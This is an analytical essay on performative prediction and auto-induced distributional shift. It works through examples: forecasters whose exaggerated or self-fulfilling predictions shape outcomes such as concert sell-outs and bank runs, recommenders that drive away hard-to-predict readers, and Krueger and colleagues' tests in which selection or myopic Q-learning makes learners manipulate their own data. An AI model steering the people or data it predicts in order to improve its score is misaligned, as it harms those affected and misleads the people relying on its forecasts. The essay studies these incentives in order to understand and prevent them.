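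They also limit how far a stable model can be from an optimal one. The distance is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. In the concert example, this limit is 0.5, and the actual distance, between 0.6 and 1, is 0.4. With ε = 0.01, the limit would be 0.01. So when a model barely affects its data, retraining that ignores the effect still finds a nearly optimal model. When the effect is strong, the guarantee allows a large gap between the model that retraining finds and the one that would score best.

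Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) assumes that a share α of the data comes from a source that the model cannot influence and that may drift over time. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − α)ρ. With ρ = 1.5, retraining might never settle if the model influenced all of the data, but the factor falls to 0.75 if half of the data are beyond its influence. The stable model moves as the outside source drifts, and retraining can follow it closely only if it moves slowly.

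These results measure change in the model's parameters, which works poorly for neural networks because two networks with very different parameters can make nearly the same predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) therefore studies repeated retraining when the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters.

### Learning without regret

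Assuming that the data responds weakly and smoothly to changes in the model is a serious restriction. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. A tiny change in a prediction can decide whether a student gets help, so an arbitrarily small change in the model can cause a jump in the data.

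With such jumps, there may be no stable model. Farina and Perdomo take an example from the 2020 paper in which a model predicts a number with a single value θ between 0 and 1. The number turns out to be 1 if θ is at most one half, and 0 otherwise, so no θ matches the outcome it produces. Retraining on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Even where a stable model exists, computing it may be impractical. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that the problem is PPAD-hard once ρ exceeds 1. This makes it at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

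Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by allowing a mixture of models. The system picks one of the models at random for each prediction. The mixture is stable if no single model has a lower expected loss than the mixture on the data that the mixture produces.

Such mixtures come from no-regret algorithms, a standard tool of online learning. In each round t, the algorithm chooses a model θₜ and then sees an example zₜ. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model on the same examples. In a no-regret algorithm, the regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows, even if an adversary chooses each example after seeing the model. The guarantee therefore also covers examples that depend on the model.

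Their main theorem is that a mixture giving equal weight to θ₁, …, θ_T is stable to within Regret/T, however the data respond. To prove it, they compare the algorithm with an arbitrary fixed model θ*. In each round, let the *expected gap* be the expected loss of θₜ minus that of θ* on data from D(θₜ), and let the *observed gap* be the same difference on the one example that arrived. Then

expected gap = (expected gap − observed gap) + observed gap

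The observed gaps average at most Regret/T, by the definition of regret. The part in brackets is sampling error. The algorithm has already fixed θₜ when zₜ is drawn from D(θₜ), so this error is zero on average whatever happened in earlier rounds. Adding the two parts gives the theorem. The proof requires no assumption about how D(θ) depends on θ.

In the example without a stable model, suppose the algorithm retrains on all past outcomes and so predicts their average. Starting from 0, its predictions are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching one half. (The paper's formula puts some of them below one half, apparently by mistake, but this does not affect the conclusion.) The outcomes keep alternating between 1 and 0, and no single prediction does better on such data than one half. The mixture is therefore stable in the limit. It is also optimal in this example, though not in general.

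For the concert forecasts, the theorem guarantees that if the newspaper always forecasts the average of past outcomes, the mixture of its first T forecasts is stable to within (1 + ln T)/T. After a thousand concerts, that bound is about 0.008.

Regret also explains why these algorithms do not exploit their influence on the data. It compares θ* with θₜ on examples that θₜ helped to produce. When the newspaper forecasts 0.6 and 60 percent of concerts sell out, its expected loss is 0.24, whereas a forecast of 1 would have had an expected loss of 0.40 on the same concerts. The honest forecast is therefore better by this measure. If the comparison instead used the concerts that a forecast of 1 would have produced, the loss for that forecast would be 0.20, and an algorithm that minimised this other kind of regret would learn to exaggerate.

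Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to several learners that affect the same data, such as competing navigation apps, and to data that depend on every earlier model, which may be true of listening habits on a music platform. Their conclusion that common learning procedures prevent runaway feedback loops is too broad for systems in current use. Their guarantees for retraining and gradient descent assume convex losses, but the loss of a deep network is not convex in its parameters. Companies also usually deploy their latest model, not one chosen at random from all the models they have trained.

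### Stability does not make a shift harmless

The newspaper's stable forecast raised the share of concerts that sell out from 30 to 60 percent. Retraining caused this shift by repeatedly correcting the forecast, without any incentive to do so. The forecast would have been just as stable if the event had been a loan default or a bank run.

A stable model can even have the worst possible score. Suppose the concert sells out with probability 0.2 + 0.6θ. The only stable forecast is 0.5, and its expected loss of 0.25 is the highest of any forecast. Forecasts of 0 and 1 each have an expected loss of 0.20. Since ρ is 0.6, retraining still converges to 0.5 from any starting point. Farina and Perdomo note that earlier work, including Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), had already shown that stable solutions can maximise the performative risk. A newspaper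 that wants honest forecasts may be content with this result, since 0.5 is the only forecast that equals the resulting probability of a sell-out.

There can also be several stable forecasts. Suppose both 0.3 and 0.95 are stable for some event. Each is self-fulfilling and perfectly calibrated, but the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 at the lower forecast and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 at the higher one. Which one retraining reaches depends on where it starts. A company that trained several models from different starting points and kept the most accurate would choose 0.95, whether or not anyone wanted the event to happen, because an event that almost always happens is easier to predict.

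Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability θ of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability is

f(θ) = θ − 1.5(θ − 0.1)(θ − 0.6)(θ − 0.9)

The stable forecasts for the probability of a bank run are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Retraining converges to 0.1 if it starts below 0.6, and to 0.9 if it starts above. The expected squared error is 0.09 in both cases, although a run is nine times as likely at 0.9 as at 0.1. A forecaster that minimised the performative risk would make a run even more likely. It would announce that a run is certain, which raises the probability to 94.6 percent and gives a loss of 0.054, whereas the lowest loss it could achieve while steering readers away from a run is about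 0.078.

Krueger and colleagues also list self-fulfilling prophecies among the harms that could follow if designers mismanage a learner's incentives. Their example is a system that drives up the price of an asset it holds by publicly predicting that the price will rise.

Testing a model on a small group may not expose these problems. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that tests a route-planning model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test group's behaviour confirms the predictions while the wider population's behaviour refutes them. The paper also proves limits on the model's error after release, but these weaken as more people change their behaviour in response to the model. A company that wants to change what people do must therefore accept learning about them less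 reliably.

### Scoring rules when the forecast matters

Researchers have long designed scores that encourage honest forecasts. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can maximize their expected score only by reporting their actual beliefs. Examples include squared error, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, and the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is also the usual training objective for large language models. The guarantee assumes that the forecast cannot affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) reports that McCarthy's 1956 paper states this assumption explicitly and that most later work leaves it implicit.

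Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is public, so honest forecasts are the same as stable ones. They prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can give a dishonest forecast a better score than the only honest one, even when the world dampens the forecast's influence. If the world's response is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no honest forecast is optimal, leaving aside forecasts that assign some outcome zero probability.

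The fitting term of the gradient is zero at an honest forecast, so the forecast can be optimal only if the influence term happens to be zero too. In the concert example, this happens only at a forecast of 0.5, where the loss is the same whether or not the concert sells out.

The more a forecast influences the outcome, the further the best-scoring forecast can be from the true probability. For a yes-or-no event scored by squared error, the results of Oesterheld and colleagues imply that this error is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from one half. In the concert example, that limit is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the actual error is 0.2. They also simulated 948 randomly generated worlds with five possible outcomes each. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, which is large enough to matter to anyone relying on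 the forecast. These were toy worlds with linear responses, so the figure may not apply to real forecasts.

For yes-or-no events, a better scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But the penalties for inaccuracy must then vary enormously. With an influence of 0.5 and an allowed error of 0.01, measured as the distance between the two probability distributions, the rule from Oesterheld and colleagues makes accuracy matter about 360 times as much near a probability of two thirds as near one half. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and they expect a model trained on one to predict poorly wherever the penalties are small. When several forecasts are honest, their rule also favours either the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small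 error.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) studied a narrower model of yes-or-no forecasts that includes audits. Strictly proper scoring rules failed to deter manipulation in this model too, but Chan found a simple class of rules that did. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that Chan's analysis assumes particular forms of influence, whereas their own results hold for any form.

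Changing how the forecaster learns may be a promising approach. In repeated retraining, the forecaster adjusts its forecast to the latest outcomes while treating those outcomes as fixed. Under suitable conditions, this leads to an honest forecast. If several honest forecasts are possible, the one it reaches depends on accidents such as the starting point, not on which outcome is easiest to predict. This removes a motive for manipulation, but when forecasts of a calm bank and a bank run would each come true if made, chance decides which one happens. Another approach is to train the forecaster to predict what would happen if nobody read its forecasts.

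### How auto-induced distributional shift differs from performative prediction

David Krueger considers ADS closely related to performative prediction but slightly more general, because it also covers systems that act without predicting anything, such as a robot that learns to walk. He thinks the main difference is in the questions researchers ask, and that those working on performative prediction have been slow to study the incentive to cause a shift. He therefore considers research on causal influence diagrams closer to his own.

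The two fields can also judge the same result differently. Kehrenberg and colleagues write that the optimal model is typically more desirable than a stable one because it has the lowest possible risk. For the newspaper, the optimal model is one whose exaggerated forecasts fill concert halls. Krueger and his co-authors would count this as cheating if the newspaper only wanted to know how many concerts would sell out.

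## How selecting among learners reveals the incentive

Unlike ordinary retraining, a process that compares whole learners by their scores accounts for each learner's effect on its data, because the score reflects any changes the learner's earlier outputs made to that data. The company with twenty recommenders could therefore end up copying one that had driven its difficult readers away.

In their 2019 workshop paper, Krueger and colleagues warned that online training with meta-learning can create a hidden incentive to cause distributional shift. Meta-learning uses machine learning to improve the learning procedure itself. An inner loop trains learners in the ordinary way, and an outer loop uses the results to adjust the learners or select among them. The 2020 paper instead describes the outer loop as only revealing an incentive that was already present. To demonstrate this, the researchers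 trained learners in their two unit tests with and without an outer loop.

### Population-based training

Their main outer loop was population-based training (PBT), which researchers at the AI company DeepMind developed to choose hyperparameters. These are settings that ordinary training does not adjust, such as the learning rate. The best settings often change in the course of training, and trying out each candidate in a separate full run is expensive. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed training many learners in parallel and repeatedly shifting effort towards the ones that are doing well. In the version that Krueger and colleagues used, each round has four steps:

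1. Train every learner separately for an interval of T inner-loop steps.
2. Score every learner.
3. Replace the worst 20 percent with copies of learners from the best 20 percent.
4. Change the hyperparameters of all learners slightly at random, then begin the next interval.

The original version changes a learner's hyperparameters only when that learner has just copied another, for example by multiplying each setting by 0.8 or 1.2.

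The copies in step 3 include the parameters as well as the hyperparameters, so a replaced learner gets everything the better one has learned, and whatever behaviour earned the high score spreads directly. Suppose one learner out of 100 has an unusual habit that keeps it and all its copies in the top fifth. Each of the 20 replaced learners has a 1 in 20 chance of copying any given member of the top fifth, so the number of learners with the habit doubles each round on average until it passes 20, then grows by 20 a round. If training does not erase the habit first, the whole population has it after about nine rounds.

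Krueger and colleagues chose PBT partly because it selects parameters directly and does so many times within a single training run. Most other meta-learning methods have less control over the parameters. Bayesian optimisation, for example, typically proposes hyperparameters for a run, observes the result and proposes new ones for the next run, so it can influence the parameters only through the hyperparameters.

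PBT also lets designers select learners on a different measure from the one that gradient descent optimises. Jaderberg and colleagues present this as its main purpose. In one experiment, they trained translation models in the usual way but selected them on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, which engineers usually cannot optimise directly. In reinforcement learning, they also found that when an agent happens to explore in a lucky direction, what it has learned spreads quickly, so the whole population benefits. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) reports that populations can gain a great deal from such luck even when nobody tunes any hyperparameters. The outer loop treats a learner that stumbles on a profitable way to change its own data like any other lucky learner.

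An outer loop can reveal an incentive for ADS only if the learner's outputs can affect its score by changing its data or environment. The translation models' BLEU scores came from a fixed collection of news texts from 2012, which no model could alter. Selecting on those scores may reveal an incentive to overfit the collection, but not to change it. In the two environments of the 2020 paper, each learner's score depends on how its own outputs have changed its environment.

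### The prediction test

In the supervised test, a learner predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step. It receives no inputs, and both numbers have a mean of zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ depends on a hidden state s: it is σ² when s = 1, and when s = 0, y₁ is exactly zero. The learner's prediction for y₂ determines the next state. If it is above 0.5, the next state is 0, and otherwise it is 1. (The paper's introduction swaps the two numbers.)

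Writing ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ for the predictions, the expected sum of the squared errors at one step is

sσ² + ŷ₁² + 1 + ŷ₂²

In either state, the best predictions for the current step are 0 and 0. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.5² = 0.25 to the expected loss. But it also puts the next step in state 0, which removes σ² from the loss there. A learner that does this at every step has an average loss of about 1.25, compared with 1 + σ² for a learner that always predicts 0. Influencing the state therefore pays when

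σ² > 0.25

With σ² = 1, for instance, it lowers the average loss from 2 to 1.25. The learner now predicts y₂ less accurately, and it predicts y₁ better only because y₁ no longer varies. A recommender makes the same trade-off when it shows hard-to-predict readers off-putting articles until they leave.

Gradient descent never finds this advantage, because the expected slope of the current loss with respect to ŷ₂ is 2ŷ₂, so training always pulls the prediction back towards 0. Adding the influence term from the theory of performative prediction would not help either, because the whole advantage appears in one jump at 0.5, and raising the prediction from 0 to 0.01 has no effect on the next state.

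An outer loop can select for crossing the threshold without a gradient, as long as one learner has already crossed it, which can happen through random variation in training. Stochastic gradient descent moves a prediction towards the most recent examples. If the learning rate is so high that the learner repeats the last value of y₂, its prediction exceeds 0.5 about 31 percent of the time. With a very low learning rate, the prediction stays close to 0 and almost never exceeds 0.5.

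### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The reinforcement-learning test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the test, a single agent plays against its own previous move and receives these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
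|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did at the previous step, defecting now earns 1/2 more than cooperating. But it reduces the reward at the next step by 1, regardless of which action the agent takes then.

To find the long-run average, let q be the share of steps on which the agent cooperates. The reward at each step is −1/2, plus 1 if the agent cooperated last time, minus 1/2 if it cooperates now. Over a long run, the share of previous moves that were cooperative is also q, so the average reward is

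q − q/2 − 1/2 = (q − 1)/2

An agent that always defects gets an average reward of −1/2, one that cooperates half the time gets −1/4, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The average depends only on how often the agent cooperates, not on the order of its moves.

The agent has one parameter, which sets its probability of defecting, and it does not observe its previous move. The inner loop trains it by REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, so it should learn to defect.

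Krueger and colleagues say that an agent fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects, even though cooperation earns more in the long run. The agent's previous move is part of the situation it faces at the next step, so an agent that cooperates accepts a lower reward now in return for a better situation later. This is how an agent benefits from ADS. The designers set the discount factor to 0 because they did not want the agent to do this. If they had wanted a high long-run reward, they could have used a discount factor above 1/2, so that the future gain of 1, once discounted, outweighed the immediate loss of 1/2.

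They also varied β, the change in the current reward when the agent cooperates. The average reward is then q(1 + β) − 1/2. The main experiments use β = −1/2. At β = 0, cooperating has no effect on the current reward. At positive values, it raises the current reward, so even a myopic agent should learn to cooperate. These variants are baselines that help separate a systematic tendency to cooperate from randomness or poor training.

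### What the outer loop changed

Without an outer loop, the learners passed both tests and almost never revealed the incentive. With PBT and large populations, they often failed, although the loss and rewards were unchanged. PBT scored each learner on its result in the last step of each interval, so the score did not explicitly call for maximising long-run performance either. In the dilemma, Krueger and colleagues compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. As they had expected, failure became more common as populations grew and as the intervals between selections shortened.

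Larger populations are more likely to contain an exceptional learner for PBT to copy. In the dilemma, the researchers drew each agent's initial parameter at random from a standard normal distribution, so each agent had about a 1.4 percent chance of starting with a cooperation rate above 90 percent. The chance of having at least one such agent is 13 percent in a population of 10 and 76 percent in a population of 100. A population of 1,000 has about 14 of them on average. Noise during training produces more outliers.

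According to Krueger and colleagues, shorter intervals give the outer loop more opportunities to influence the population. They also leave the inner loop less time to undo the effects of selection. Suppose a learner in the prediction test has copied a prediction of 0.6 for y₂, and each training step moves it 2 percent of the way back towards 0 on average. The prediction falls below 0.5 at the tenth step. If PBT selects every step, it can copy the behaviour again long before then, but if it selects every 100 steps, the prediction falls to about 0.08 before the next selection and the behaviour is gone. In the dilemma, the pull towards defecting is proportional to q(1 − q), so the pull on an agent that cooperates 99 percent of the time is only about 4 percent of the pull on one that cooperates half the time. Ordinary training is therefore slow to change strong cooperators once selection has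 produced them.

*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) analyses the extreme case in which training is much faster than selection. Between selections, a learner's parameters settle into a distribution that depends only on its hyperparameters, so the parameters it copied make no lasting difference. Selection favours the hyperparameters with the best average results. The theory assumes that a learner's score depends only on its current parameters and hyperparameters, so it does not cover ADS, but it suggests what would happen in the prediction test if the intervals between selections were very long.

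Selection could then encourage influence only through the learning rate, by favouring learners whose predictions are noisy enough to sometimes exceed 0.5. Noise of variance v in ŷ₂ adds v to the average loss, but the loss falls by σ² whenever the prediction exceeds 0.5. With v = 0.25, this happens 16 percent of the time, so the noise lowers the average loss only if σ² is above 1.6. The best choice of v reduces this threshold to about 1.5, and noise in the other prediction would raise it. For a learner that holds its prediction just above 0.5, the threshold is only 0.25. Copying parameters can therefore reveal the incentive in environments where tuning the learning rate alone would leave it hidden.

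Experiments on more ordinary tasks also suggest that copying parameters matters. When Jaderberg and colleagues applied PBT to agents playing in three-dimensional mazes and similar levels, copying only the parameters helped somewhat, but also copying and tuning the hyperparameters worked best. In a toy problem with two learners, copying solutions produced most of the gain.

The tests by Krueger and colleagues are good evidence that an outer loop can make a learner exploit an opportunity for ADS that it would otherwise ignore, but they are little evidence of how often this happens in practice. The researchers built the incentives in by hand, made them large and had the reward for influence arrive just one step later. The learners have one or two parameters, so a random change to a single parameter can produce the rewarded behaviour. A news recommender would have to find a whole pattern of recommendations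 that drives away the right readers, and random differences between copies of a large network may never produce one. PBT also increased the shift in the researchers' simulated news service, which uses a small neural network, but they had built that possibility into the simulation too.

The amount of noise in the experiments is also somewhat unclear. The paper gives a learning rate of 0.001 for the prediction test, but also states that all experiments started with learning rates between 0.01 and 1. This matters because a rate of 0.001 would almost never push a prediction above 0.5 by chance, while a rate of 1 would do so regularly.

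### The longer time horizon

The failures may occur because the outer loop evaluates learners over a longer period than the inner loop does. But PBT also copies parameters, compares learners with one another and changes their learning rates. To isolate the effect of the time horizon, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT in the dilemma with a second use of REINFORCE. The inner loop still trained the agent on its immediate reward alone, while the outer loop adjusted the same parameter to increase the sum of the rewards over the last T steps.

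A short calculation shows what this outer loop should favour. Compare an agent that cooperates at all T steps with one that defects at all of them, starting from the same previous move. Cooperating costs 1/2 at each of the T steps. It gains 1 at every step except the first, where the reward depends on a move made before the period began. The difference in total reward is

(T − 1) − T/2 = T/2 − 1

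At T = 1, cooperating earns 1/2 less in total than defecting, so the outer loop favours defecting, as the inner loop does. At T = 2 the totals are equal. At T = 10 cooperating earns 4 more, and at T = 100 it earns 49 more.

The experimental results were consistent with this, as the agents behaved non-myopically only when T was greater than 1. The longer intervals were 10 and 100 steps, well past the break-even point. Since this outer loop does not replace any agents with copies of others, PBT's selection method cannot be necessary for failure. A longer evaluation period is sufficient, provided the outer loop is strong enough to overcome the inner loop's training.

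The result also shows that a discount factor of 0 guarantees little, because it applies to only one training process. An engineer can add another process that rewards the agent for long-run results while leaving the discount factor at 0.

But PBT also failed the dilemma test at T = 1, when each selection follows a single step of training, so the time horizon is not the whole explanation.

### Selection can be short-sighted too

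Research on PBT at a larger scale seems at first to contradict the unit tests. Engineers who use PBT often complain that it gives too little weight to later performance. Jaderberg and colleagues had already called it "inherently greedy", meaning that it favours whatever performs best at the moment of selection. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) gives a clear example. When a network learns to classify photographs, keeping the learning rate high for much of the run usually gives the best final result, but lowering it brings an immediate improvement. PBT therefore lowered the rate early. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, its networks ended with an average accuracy of 71.7 percent, against 76.6 percent for a hand-tuned schedule. A modified version that also selected for how fast learners were improving reached 76.5 percent.

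Doulazmi and colleagues trace the problem to the interval between selections, which sets how far ahead PBT optimises. In their work with simulated robots, selecting too often made the learners too similar and left them stuck with mediocre solutions. Over long runs, PBT could do worse than a random search that never replaces any learners. They got better results by dividing 32 agents into four groups and letting some groups train up to 50 times longer than others between selections.

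In these studies, more frequent selection made PBT more short-sighted, whereas in the unit tests it made learners more likely to sacrifice immediate performance for a later gain. The results probably differ because the gain takes longer to arrive in these studies. In the unit tests it arrives at the next step, so a learner that has changed its behaviour soon performs better than the others. The benefit of keeping a high learning rate may take most of a training run to appear, and by then PBT has replaced the learners that kept their rate high.

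Many real opportunities for ADS resemble the learning-rate case. Suppose a recommender needs three months of off-putting articles to drive its difficult readers away. If the company selects among recommenders every week, this one will rank near the bottom during those months and will probably be eliminated. With yearly selection, it has nine months to benefit from its easier audience and can finish the year with the highest score.

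Copying adds another delay, because a replaced learner in the unit tests takes over the better learner's parameters but stays in its own copy of the environment. It has to make the sacrifice itself before it benefits, which takes one step. A copied recommender would show the articles that drove the other recommender's readers away, but its own difficult readers would still be there at first, so its accuracy would fall before it rose. Weekly selection would again tend to remove it during that period. The unit tests' finding that shorter intervals cause more failures is therefore unlikely to hold where people or markets take months to respond.

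## How a learner that ignores the future can still learn to invest in it

Population-based training (PBT) made agents cooperate with their past selves even when it scored each agent on a single reward, so a longer time horizon cannot be the only cause. Krueger and colleagues propose a second mechanism, the correlation between an agent's past and current moves. An agent that usually repeats its last move tends to be in a state that its earlier moves produced. If it cannot observe that state, it attributes the state's effect on the reward to its current move.

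The news recommender could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it records its accuracy with each kind of article, but not how many difficult readers remain. After months of off-putting articles, most of those readers are gone, so its recorded accuracy for off-putting articles is high. The recorded accuracy for its best guesses is lower, because that record comes from months when the difficult readers were still there. A recommender that chooses the kind of article with the better record may keep driving difficult readers away, although its training gives no weight to future accuracy.

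To find out whether correlation alone is enough, the researchers removed the outer loop and used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 to train agents on the prisoner's dilemma test.

### Two averages that meet

With this discount factor, the agent keeps one number for each action, the average of the immediate rewards that have followed it. If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be either action, these averages would be

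Q(defect) = (−1/2 + 1/2) / 2 = 0

Q(cooperate) = (−1 + 0) / 2 = −1/2

and the agent would learn to defect. But the agent takes the action with the higher average and explores on only 10 percent of steps. If exploring means choosing either action with equal probability, about 5 percent of its moves differ from the one it currently prefers. The rewards it collects therefore depend heavily on which action that is:

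| | Average reward for cooperating | Average reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| While the agent prefers to cooperate | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| While the agent prefers to defect | −0.95 | −0.45 |

In each row, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating. But most of the agent's experience of cooperating comes from the first row, and most of its experience of defecting comes from the second. An agent that has spent time in both rows therefore compares about −0.05 for cooperating with about −0.45 for defecting, so cooperating looks better.

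Occasional defections do not end the cooperation for long. While the agent is cooperating, each exploratory defection usually earns 1/2, so Q(defect) rises until it overtakes Q(cooperate). The agent then starts to defect, but a defection that follows another defection earns −1/2. Q(defect) falls quickly because the agent has defected so rarely that each new reward moves the average a lot. Q(cooperate) hardly changes in the meantime because the agent is not cooperating. Once Q(defect) drops below Q(cooperate), the agent goes back to cooperating. The first cooperative move earns −1, but this lowers Q(cooperate) only slightly because it is averaged with many earlier rewards.

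In 10 of 30 runs, agents cooperated most of the time, and both averages stayed near −0.07. Every reward goes into one average or the other, so the overall average reward was also about −0.07. An agent that cooperates on a share q of its steps earns an average of (q − 1)/2 per step, so these agents must have cooperated about 86 percent of the time. This fits the researchers' plots, which show 80 to 90 percent.

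The same figure gives the typical length of each phase. A run of L cooperative moves earns −1 on the first move and 0 on each later one, an average of −1/L. A run of M defections earns 1/2 on the first move and −1/2 on each later one, an average of 1/M − 1/2. Setting both averages to −0.07 gives about 14 cooperative moves followed by two or three defections.

The other 20 agents learned to defect, with Q(cooperate) near −0.92 and Q(defect) near −0.45, close to the values in the second row of the table. Krueger and colleagues extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000 and still saw cooperation, though they did not prove that it lasts forever.

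### Why the agents needed a cooperative start

Cooperation emerged only under special starting conditions, without which every agent learned to defect. The researchers set the agent to start in the state "cooperated last time", which would otherwise have been its initial state half the time. They also gave it one synthetic memory of defecting after a defection, so Q(defect) started at −1/2.

The rewards may explain this. Suppose an agent's first cooperative move comes after a defection. Its Q(cooperate) is then −1, while Q(defect) can never fall below −1/2. The agent will keep defecting and cooperate only when it explores. Those cooperative moves will usually follow another defection and earn another −1, so the agent would have to cooperate by chance several times in a row to raise the average. With the special start, the agent's first cooperative move earns 0, which is more than the remembered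 −1/2.

Even then, a third of the agents cooperated and the rest did not, and the timing of the first exploratory defection may explain much of the difference. Suppose one agent has cooperated 19 times and another only twice. Each then defects twice, earning 1/2 and then −1/2, and cooperates again, earning −1. Both now have a Q(defect) of −0.17, counting the synthetic memory. But Q(cooperate) is −1/20 = −0.05 for the first agent, which keeps cooperating, and −1/3 for the second, which goes back to defecting. When Q(defect) later falls below −1/3, the second agent cooperates again, but this lowers its Q(cooperate) to −1/2 and leaves it stuck defecting.

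Because the experiment depends on a contrived start, it proves that myopic Q-learning can fail the test but doesn't estimate how often it would. The mechanism also occurs in a less artificial setting. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) studied two independent, myopic learners playing an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. They also cycle between long periods of joint cooperation and short periods of joint defection. When one starts defecting, the other soon follows, so both quickly lower their estimates of defecting while keeping their outdated, favourable estimates of cooperating. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling and prove that it can sustain high prices between competing pricing algorithms that have no scheme for punishing a price cut.

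They trace the effect to unequal learning rates. Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action just taken, so the estimate for the other action becomes outdated. Learners that update every action's estimate at the same rate do not fall into the cycle. In the test against a past self, an agent could do this by also recording what the other action would have earned after the same previous move. Q(defect) would then always be 1/2 higher than Q(cooperate), but the agent would need to know a reward that it never received.

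More exploration should also weaken the correlation. An agent that acted entirely at random would encounter both states equally often and learn that defecting gives a higher reward. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that, in the two-player game, coupling disappears once the exploration rate exceeds a threshold that depends on the payoffs.

### Five agents and one defector

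Correlation can also explain how PBT sustains cooperation when it selects after every step (T = 1). An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it probably earns 0, whereas an agent that keeps defecting earns −1/2. Selecting on the latest reward therefore favours cooperators, even though any of them would have earned more at that step by defecting.

An appendix to the 2020 paper illustrates this with five agents, A1 to A5, that always cooperate until A1 switches to defecting. There is no inner loop, and after each step PBT replaces the agent with the lowest reward by a copy of the one with the highest. Each agent keeps its own previous move as its state, even when PBT replaces its policy. Following the rewards, with ties broken arbitrarily, gives this sequence:

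| Step | A1 | A2 | A3 to A5 | Selection after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | A2 becomes a copy of A1 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A1 becomes a copy of A2, so both still defect |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A1 becomes a copy of A3 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A1 becomes a copy of A3 again |
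| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A2 becomes a copy of A3 |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | A2 becomes a copy of A3 again |

From step 7, all five cooperate and earn 0. The appendix describes only the first two steps and then states that "the cycle repeats". It does not repeat under the paper's own reward table, because at step 3 both defectors' rewards reflect their earlier defections. The corrected sequence supports the paper's conclusion more strongly, since defection disappears.

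In a larger population, defection can last longer because a new defector's copy may replace another cooperator and do well for one step. With 100 agents, PBT makes 20 copies in total from the top 20 agents, so each new defector is copied about once on average. Some of these copies replace agents that already defect, so the number of new defectors tends to fall to zero.

The example explains how cooperation survives, but not how it begins. A lone cooperator among four defectors earns −1 on its first move, so PBT removes it immediately. In the experiments, large populations usually contained some agents that mostly cooperated from the start. The example also leaves out that the inner loop kept pushing agents towards defecting.

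### Why REINFORCE defects

The agents that passed the test without an outer loop used REINFORCE, which doesn't keep an estimate of how each action has done in the past. If p is the probability of defecting, the expected change at each step in the parameter that sets p is proportional to

p(1 − p) × [reward for defecting − reward for cooperating]

Both rewards in the brackets follow the same previous move, which raises or lowers them equally, so their difference is 1/2 whichever move that was.

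A single REINFORCE update can still go in the wrong direction. After a defection, both actions earn a negative reward, so REINFORCE makes whichever one it takes less likely. But cooperating earns −1 and defecting only −1/2, so on average the updates make defecting more likely. REINFORCE thus follows the immediate causal effect of the action, whereas the Q-learner compares cooperative moves from one period with defections from another.

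### Evidential and causal reasoning

This difference resembles the one between two philosophical accounts of rational choice, evidential and causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory rates an action by how well things can be expected to go given that the agent takes it, while causal decision theory rates it by what it would bring about. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, when one lists the possible states of the world, evidential theory requires them to be probabilistically independent of the agent's acts, while causal theory requires them to be causally independent.

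The two theories disagree about Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a thousand dollars. A predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both yields a thousand dollars more, but agents who take only the closed box tend to find the million.

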